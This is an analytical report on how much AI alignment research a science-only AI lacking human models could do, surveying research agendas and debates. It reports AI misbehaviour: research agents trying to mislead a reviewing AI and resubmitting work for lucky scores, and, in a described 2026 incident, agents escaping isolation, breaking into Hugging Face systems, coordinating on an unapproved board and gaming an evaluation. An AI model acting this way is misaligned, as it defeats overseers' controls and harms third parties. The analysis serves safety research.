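Solving the problem takes no knowledge of people in eight of the eleven cases. In the other three (keeping an operator informed, certifying a grid and reading a language model), the research is partly about people or their writing. Judging a solution takes a lot of knowledge of people in those three cases and in the debate case.

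Every case is rated "some" for choosing the question, partly because people chose nearly all of these questions. A machine can choose a question too, as the program Graffiti did when it posed one of the mathematical conjectures. But a machine would have less reason to ask how to build an agent that obeys a shutdown button unless somebody told it why people want one.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. These cases all contain something a mathematician could state, so they can't show how common such problems are. "None" also describes the problem, not its solver. People or language models trained on human text solved the problems in all ten alignment cases, so a science-only AI has yet to show that it could.

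### Sorting the field

To estimate how much of the field has this structure, we need a list of what alignment researchers work on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue by Arb Research, divides the field into agendas, which are lines of work with similar methods, aims or people. Excluding entries for companies, the data table on the review's website has 74 agendas with 772 listed papers and posts.

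The quickest estimate comes from counting the nine agendas that the catalogue lists under "Theory", which make up 12% of the agendas and 8% of the papers. But this leaves out formal work listed elsewhere, such as debate and guaranteed-safe AI, and includes some theory that depends on facts about people.

The grouping below is this report's own, based on the catalogue's short summaries. An agenda is "workable without human models" if a system could tackle its typical problems and check the answers using only definitions, simulated agents or networks trained on synthetic tasks. An agenda has a "formal core" if people must first supply a term, a measurement or a trained network, but a substantial part of the work then needs nothing more from them. All other agendas count as dependent on human data throughout. The numbers in brackets are counts of listed papers.

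| Group | Agendas | Number of agendas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable without human models | Theory for aligning multiple AIs (12), agent foundations (10), natural abstractions (10), behaviour alignment theory (10), high-actuation spaces (7), heuristic explanations (5), tiling agents (4) | 7 | 58 |
| Formal core | Sparse coding (44), reverse engineering (33), learning dynamics (14), representation geometry (13), data attribution (12), reinforcement learning safety (11), extracting latent knowledge (9), other corrigibility (9), learning-theoretic agenda (6), debate (6), guaranteed-safe AI (5), assistance games (5), asymptotic guarantees (4), mild optimisation (4), causal abstractions (3) | 15 | 178 |
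| Dependent on human data throughout | All others, including red-teaming (57), capability evaluations (34), control (22), unlearning (18), emergent misalignment (17), character training (13) | 52 | 536 |

Research on natural abstractions includes Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents. Heuristic explanations are ARC's attempt to use a network's structure to estimate what it will do. Research on tiling agents is about whether an agent that modifies itself will stay aligned. Red-teaming means attacking a model to see what it can be made to do, and character training is meant to give a chatbot traits such as honesty. People would have to explain most of these attacks and traits to a science-only AI.

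### Borderline cases

The largest uncertainty concerns interpretability. Six of the agendas with a formal core (sparse coding, reverse engineering, learning dynamics, representation geometry, data attribution and extracting latent knowledge) mostly study language models. Their methods are largely mathematical, but a language model contains a lot of information about people, so a cautious developer might not let a science-only AI examine one. These six agendas have 125 papers, or 16% of the total.

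A strict sorting would therefore move all six to the group that depends on human data, and would move three agendas from "workable without human models" to "formal core". Natural abstractions is partly meant to translate human concepts, and behaviour alignment theory includes work on shutdown, where an operator matters. High-actuation spaces, an agenda for inferring an AI's goals without assuming a particular kind of hardware, is too early in its development to classify with much confidence.

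A generous classification would count causal abstractions, mild optimisation and the learning-theoretic agenda as research that can be done without models of humans. Researchers could use only synthetic tasks to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm, or whether an agent avoids pushing its score to extremes. The learning-theoretic agenda tries to describe humans and AIs with the same mathematics, so much of it may need no facts about humans in particular.

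Under the generous sorting, five more agendas would also have a formal core: control, model diffing, weak-to-strong generalization, and evaluations of steganography and of self-replication. For example, control researchers design ways to get useful work out of an AI that may be trying to sabotage that work. Part of this is a game between a defender and a saboteur, which a science-only AI could analyse once people had defined sabotage.

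By this count, 4 to 10 agendas are workable without human models, 12 to 17 have a formal core, and 47 to 58 depend on human data throughout.

An agenda's purpose is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 6 agendas to corrigibility and 24 to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, including assistance games and reinforcement learning safety. Yet a science-only AI that didn't know what a person preferred could still prove, under stated assumptions, how quickly an assistant would learn those preferences.

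### Agendas, papers, staff and money

The share also depends on the unit of counting and on how much weight a formal core gets. The ranges below run from the strict sorting to the generous one.

| Unit | Workable without human models | Plus half of the formal-core agendas | Plus all of the formal-core agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas | 5–14% | 14–25% | 22–36% |
| Papers | 4–9% | 9–23% | 14–36% |
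| Staff | 1–4% | 4–15% | 8–26% |

If each agenda with a formal core counts as half, the original sorting puts the share at about 20% of agendas, 19% of papers and 12% of staff. Half is a convention, since nobody has measured how much of the work in these agendas is formal.

The staff figures are very rough. The catalogue gives ranges such as "10-50", and the calculation uses the middle of each range and treats "100+" as 100. It also adds 500 people for the companies' teams that adjust models after initial training, which the catalogue puts above 500 but the data table leaves blank. The total is about 2,500, whereas *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 620 people in technical AI safety. The catalogue lists many people under several agendas, and the two sources probably also differ in whom they include. The catalogue has no staff figure for agent foundations or debate.

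Even so, purely formal work almost certainly employs only a small share of the field's staff. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the three largest categories are miscellaneous technical research (mostly empirical), language model safety and interpretability. It lists MIRI's agent foundations work, with ten people, as having closed in 2024.

Public funding gives a different impression. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, and the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million. At least 69% of their combined funding therefore goes to a programme with a formal core. AISI chose the Alignment Project's first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics.

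But companies pay for most of the work on current models. If each of those 500 people earned £200,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, their salaries alone would total £100 million a year, while ARIA's £59 million covers several years. The catalogue doesn't add up funding, so any percentage for the whole field would be a guess. The Alignment Project isn't a fair sample either, because *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that its research list deliberately favours areas the field underrates.

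The catalogue has its own weaknesses. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader reported that one entry gave invented titles for three real links. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the catalogue covers the year to 30 November 2025, and the same work can appear under several agendas. It mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about, so it probably leaves out unpublished company work, which would lower the formal share if included, and early theory, which would raise it.

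### What an AI with human knowledge has done

Some AI systems that do know about people have already worked on problems that depend on human data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another AI checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers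 from a stronger model.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closes, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40% overall, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

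The table gives the best score for each failure. The last column is this report's own judgment of whether somebody could pose and score a version of the problem without human concepts.

| Failure | Gap closed | Possible without human concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Yes: exploiting a stated score that differs from a known true one |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Yes: obeying commands that arrive as data |
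| Hallucination | 40% | Yes: making claims that don't follow from given premises |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Yes: reporting more confidence than accuracy justifies |
| Deception | 82% | Partly: contradicting what the network represents, but not under social pressure |
| Power seeking | 41% | Partly: gathering resources, but not whether doing so is justified |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Partly: trusting an unreliable hint, but not flattery |
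| Jailbreaks | 67% | No: people decide which requests are harmful |
| Social bias | 60% | No: people decide which groups and differences matter |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No: what is private depends on the setting and on social rules |

Concealing uncertainty is the easiest case to study without a model of humans. Suppose a network adds large numbers and reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, but only 700 are right. An experimenter can measure this overconfidence and test ways to reduce it without consulting anyone. Privacy is the hardest case to study this way. A program can check whether a network reveals a marked number, but it can't determine that a patient's diagnosis may be shared with her doctor and not with her employer.

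On average, the agents closed 64% of the gap for the four failures marked "yes", 50% for the three marked "partly" and 61% for the three marked "no". The failures were tested on different models and benchmarks, so the differences between these averages mean little, but the agents clearly made progress on problems that involve many human concepts. Even the reward hacking benchmarks involved such concepts. One consisted of text adventures in which the reward conflicted with ethical behaviour.

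The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, where the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They may have had side effects, though. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the samples were too small for these drops to count as significant in the capability check.

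Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 20% appears to be the average for the human ideas, since the best one closed more than half of the gap.

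In a later test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. Agents have also made progress on one of the borderline agendas. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

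### How much of that a science-only AI could do

Although the agents had knowledge of people, humans still had to choose the ten failures and check each benchmark by reading about 25 examples and 25 responses. The agents then worked on solutions, and the benchmarks were used for routine judging, some with fixed rules and some with a language model. The work was divided in much the same way in the collision avoidance case, except that here the solving also used knowledge of people.

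Some of that solving was mathematical. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both to train the model to answer a question under pressure the same way it answers the plain version. Formally, adding a clause c to an input x should not change the output. A science-only AI could propose this rule, choose a loss function and adjust the training using only the scores. In a small test, Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training objective mattered more than the data.

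Somebody still has to write the clauses. The human proposal used incentives, claims that everybody agrees, earlier commitments and emotional appeals. A science-only AI could produce millions of random clauses, but few would pressure the model, and the AI wouldn't know which ones resembled what users say. If people supplied a few hundred good examples, it could do the rest of the optimization, but the examples would teach it how people pressure each other.

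The agents' knowledge also made them harder to supervise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it got a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal, for example by planning to defend a banned dataset as a generic one. None of those eight attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this gets more dangerous where no benchmark exists, because optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

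## Whether the formalizable part includes the hard part

By most measures, a system without models of humans could work on only a small part of alignment research. The value of that work depends far more on whether it addresses what makes advanced AI hard to align than on how much of the field it covers. Researchers disagree about whether it does, mainly because they disagree about what makes alignment hard.

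### Hubinger's second premise

Hubinger supports his claim that a science-only AI can't do alignment work with a short argument:

1. Developers can trust such an AI only because it doesn't model or think about humans.
2. Alignment work means aligning AI systems with humans, which requires thinking about humans.
3. So developers can't let the AI do alignment work and still trust it.

The second premise correctly describes the field's purpose, but a task can serve that purpose without involving it. For example, an engineer can test whether an artificial heart valve's hinge survives 400 million openings without knowing anything about the patients.

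Hubinger's overview contains alignment problems of this kind. Several of the eleven proposals he reviews, including STEM AI, may require developers to ensure that a model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. He suggests this because myopia would rule out deception and might be easier to verify than the absence of deception.

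Suppose a program predicts a series of numbers, and its predictions influence the later ones. An accurate prediction today has an error of 0 but makes the next two numbers hard to predict, with an error of 3 each. A slightly wrong prediction has an error of 1 today and none later. A myopic program, which minimizes only its current error, makes the accurate prediction, while a program that minimizes its total error makes the slightly wrong one, for a total of 1 instead of 6. A science-only AI could define myopia precisely, train small networks with and without it, and look for a way to distinguish them by their weights.

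Hubinger also leaves open whether modelling the world can be sensibly distinguished from optimizing. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of search. The question has nothing to do with what anyone values. It matters for microscope AI, another proposal he reviews, in which people learn from a trained model's internals instead of letting it act.

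The premise is more plausible as a claim about the whole job of alignment. A science-only AI couldn't make a later system do what people want unless somebody told it what that is. This limitation is more serious if the steps that need people are also the hard ones.

### An AI that only wants diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares think the hardest steps are about minds in general. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Soares writes that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". He thinks choosing what to point it at is a much smaller part.

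MIRI's diamond maximizer problem is to design an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a crystal of carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, so the designers can define this goal without asking what people want. If this AI is nearly as hard to design as one that cares about human welfare, most of the difficulty doesn't come from human values.

Soares says people misunderstand the problem when they propose a training method that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. By default, he expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that holds a goal. For example, an AI trained in a laboratory might learn both to grow crystals and to get high readings from the instrument that measures them. These tendencies lead to the same actions in the laboratory, but if the AI later becomes able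 to change itself, its behavior will depend on how it resolves the conflict between them, which its designers can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that keeping an AI correctable will be hard whatever its goal, which is the problem the shutdown theorems address.

If they are right, the hard part requires little knowledge of people, but that doesn't make it formalizable. Nobody has a definition that would let a program check whether a trained network cares about diamonds. Researchers lack the concept they would need to write one, just as they lack the concept they would need to say which molecules in pond water form an agent. A fast theorem prover can't do much until somebody proposes such a concept.

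The evidence for this view is also hard for outsiders to assess. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which sets out MIRI's case premise by premise, quotes Soares as saying that he thinks alignment is difficult mainly because he has found it difficult to work on.

The same argument counts against a science-only AI, because it covers systems that can reason as well as people in all the hard sciences. Scientific work at this level requires picking out the few useful thoughts from many useless ones. According to the argument, it will be hard to keep a system that steers its own thinking this well from steering events in the outside world. A system that also understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will by default want to kill everyone if it can.

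Developers of a science-only AI would withhold information about people partly to keep it from understanding its situation, but Shah expected a capable enough system to work out its situation anyway. The researchers most confident that the core of alignment doesn't involve human values therefore have reason to fear any AI able to solve that core, even one trained only on science.

### What people's values refer to

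John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives Hubinger better support. People care about things in the world, such as the happiness of strangers, and not just about their own impressions. But they identify those things using their own picture of the world, which is incomplete and partly wrong. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI can't make ghosts happy, because they don't exist, and convincing the person that ghosts are happy wouldn't fulfil the wish, because the wish is about the ghosts and not about the person's beliefs.

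A person's values are a function of latent variables in that person's model of the world. If an AI uses the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

Asking people to rank possible outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI shows them 20 photographs from each of several possible worlds, and one of these worlds contains a mass killing that appears in 1% of photographs. About 82% of the time, none of the 20 will show it, and people will rate that world as highly as the others. When they do see it and give a low rating, the AI may learn only that they want such killings kept out of the news. Observing people's choices isn't enough either. A woman may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, but if nothing she does can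 affect him, her choices won't reveal that hope.

Wentworth calls this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but he writes that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part". An AI that makes diamonds has a similar problem. If it discovers that atoms are patterns in quantum fields, it has to work out which patterns count as diamond. The general question is when a variable in one model corresponds to something in another, and to what. Wentworth and Lorell try to answer it with natural latents, and a science-only AI could work on the theory. To apply the theory to fairness or harm, somebody would need access to people's picture of the world, so Hubinger is right about that step.

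A commenter who had written about the same problem earlier thought that human preferences come in sooner. The commenter thought researchers shouldn't impose a general method for matching models from outside, because the right way to deal with a mismatch depends on what the person would endorse. People sometimes find out that something they valued doesn't exist. A village that learns its saint's relic is a forgery, for example, might throw it away, or might decide that the centuries of devotion were what mattered. No theorem about two models determines which the villagers should do. If the commenter is right, a science-only AI could list the possible ways to match the models and work out their consequences, but people would have to choose among them.

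Shah had a similar doubt about reasoning itself. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he said there seemed to be no sharp line between good reasoning and what humans want, though he warned that he was stating his views more confidently than he held them. Garrabrant thought there might be a core of good decision-making that isn't specific to humans and that people can use but can't write down.

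Logical induction is some evidence for Garrabrant's view, because it defines good reasoning about mathematics by whether a trader could exploit it, a standard that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Shah's doubt is more convincing for practical decisions. A doctor who orders another test before operating gains certainty but delays the treatment, and how long the doctor should wait depends on what the patient would lose. A science-only AI could calculate when to stop testing if somebody told it how much the delay would harm the patient. But if every step of a plan involved a choice like this, the AI would need constant help.

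### What language models already know

Existing language models might supply the missing knowledge of people. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that these models have made one part of alignment, value identification, easier than MIRI expected. Value identification means having an explicit function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. It could also provide one without being motivated to act on it.

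Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He claims that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already on the way to solving value identification about as well as an ordinary person could. People could ask it whether an outcome was good, and it usually gave a sensible answer. It also generally did what they meant, even when that differed from what they literally said.

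Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language before it could match people in general scientific ability.

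Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He said the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which accurate predictions don't do. Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, arguing that a program that does this is also short but nobody thinks it brings alignment closer. One defender of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI's own thinking.

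A more technical reply was that better knowledge doesn't favour good goals over bad ones. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to describe in terms of what the AI already knows, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. At first, describing human welfare takes 120 bits and describing some harmful goal takes 110. After the AI has learned more about the world, they take 30 and 20 bits. The gap is still 10 bits, so the harmful goal is still about 1,000 times as likely. A science-only AI could use synthetic tasks to test whether training favours simple goals like this, but it would need a model of humans to find out how many bits human welfare takes.

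If Barnett is right, people can get many judgements about values from language models, and a science-only AI doesn't need to make those judgements itself. The main open problem would then be motivating an AI to act on them, and Yudkowsky and Soares already think motivation is the main problem. But a function that rates plans with human-level judgement might not be good enough for an AI that searches for highly rated plans, because the search would tend to find the function's mistakes. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, but an ordinary person's judgement rarely has to withstand a search like that.

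### Motivation as an experimental science

Whether an AI has the motives its developers intended may be an experimental question about AI systems, rather than one about mathematics or human psychology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith largely treats it that way. He thinks the main difficulty is that developers can't safely test whether an AI would seize control if it had the chance. They have to train and test it on safe inputs, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try.

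More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If an AI behaves well on 3,000 randomly chosen safe inputs, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such inputs. But this result gives no upper bound on how often it would misbehave if it had a real opportunity to escape.

Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and they make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour. They then study how its behaviour carries over from safe inputs to dangerous ones, until they are confident that the AI will follow instructions on those too. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out seizing control. He hopes that researchers can support this work by combining tools for examining how the AI thinks with a behavioural science of AI, since they can run vast numbers of controlled experiments that no psychologist could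 run on people.

A science-only AI could do such experiments on simulated agents. It would have more trouble with language models, which learned much of their behavior from human text. It might discover, for example, that a model breaks rules more often after certain sequences of tokens, but not that these sequences are the openings of crime novels.

Carlsmith also argues that the part requiring knowledge of people could be small. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he writes that a safe AI has to reject rogue options, such as sabotage or escape, in the situations it actually meets, but doesn't have to want the same long-term outcomes as people or have motives like theirs. An instruction such as "Never copy yourself to another computer" is much easier to define than human welfare. He expects such instructions to be relatively easy to write because most rogue behaviour plainly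 contradicts any reasonable instruction, though he thinks some cases are subtler. The hard part would then be making a trained system obey, and researchers can study much of that on systems that know nothing about people.

### The breach of July 2026

A serious failure at OpenAI gives some evidence about which part is hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board to find a way past a common hacking evaluation.

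The table separates what operators could have written as permissions from what depended on their intentions.

| What the agents did | Rule a program could check | What depended on the operators' intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet | No connection leaves the test network | Nothing |
| Entered other organizations' systems | Use only the listed machines and accounts | Nothing, once the list exists |
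| Exploited flaws in shared infrastructure | Attack only the listed targets | Nothing, once the list exists |
| Exchanged messages | Use only the listed channels | Which kinds of cooperation were acceptable |
| Looked for a way past the evaluation | No rule that covers every shortcut | The evaluation was meant to measure skill |

A short list of prohibitions could cover the most serious actions. This supports Carlsmith, since nobody needs a theory of human values to know that an agent in a test shouldn't break into another company. OpenAI already had controls against such actions, but the agents found ways around them. Better software is therefore part of the remedy, and a science-only AI could help write it and prove that it lacks specified kinds of flaws. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network protections, confined execution and monitoring,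 as well as changes to how OpenAI trains its models.

Lists of permissions always have gaps, though. Suppose an agent finds an engineer's password in a log it is allowed to read. Whether it may use the password depends on why somebody gave it access to the log. The operators can add a rule about passwords, but an agent looking for ways around the rules will eventually find a case nobody listed. An agent could handle such cases by asking itself whether the operators would object, but it would need a model of the operators to do so.

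The agents' search for a way past the evaluation is the hardest part to forbid by rule. A hacking test measures skill at finding unexpected weaknesses, so the operators can't simply ban surprising methods. A high score was useful to them only as evidence of how well the agents could hack.

At least one agent seems to have understood what was wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour over a total of six days at OpenAI. A reader's comment on the forum version quotes a passage about an agent that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take part. This suggests that, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the others failed because of their motives and not because they lacked the relevant concepts. But one agent's reasoning is weak evidence about more than a thousand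 others.

It is also unclear where the motives came from. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering that question takes experiments more than theorems. A science-only AI could run a version of these experiments by training small agents in simulated networks, rewarding them for passing tests, and measuring how often they leave their permitted area as the reward changes.

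Human judgement also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A program could stop every evaluation after such an alert, but people would have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

The breach also shows a limit of the original safety argument. The actions OpenAI lists were attacks on software, and none required persuading anyone. Keeping these agents ignorant of people would probably not have stopped them, and a science-only AI that was good at computer security might be able to carry out similar attacks.

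### Why would anyone else wait?

In a 2022 forum exchange, a critic wrote that no one, including Hubinger and Garrabrant, had offered a plausible plan for what to do with an AI that doesn't know humans exist when somebody else is going to build an unrestricted one the next year. A defender of the idea replied that a good sandbox would reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish developers would use it. The answer was that this would hold only until the developers wanted the AI to do something like improve medicine.

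The objection is stronger now, because companies have already built very capable systems that learned from human text. A developer who started on a science-only AI today would be years behind them.

One possible plan is a pivotal act, MIRI's term for using an advanced AI to prevent others from building dangerous ones. MIRI's researchers think this would require new science, which a science-only AI might be able to provide. But *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes the premise that performing such an act safely is very hard with an AI that doesn't value human survival. Stopping other developers is also partly a political problem, and a science-only AI couldn't predict how governments and companies would respond.

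The best answer to the critic is that a science-only AI can be useful without coming first or stopping anybody, because the developers of unrestricted systems could use its results. A proof that a sandbox has no flaws of a certain kind is valid whatever the AI inside it knows about people, and so is a method for finding hidden triggers in a network. Companies would have their own reasons to adopt them if they were cheap to use. After July 2026, OpenAI would presumably welcome a sandbox with such a proof, whatever it thought about human models.

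This plan still requires the results to arrive in time and to work on the systems that companies actually build. Language models can already produce proofs that a program can check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. To be worth building, a science-only AI would have to find proofs that language models can't, or do work that no program can check, where it matters that the AI doesn't know how to persuade its reviewers.
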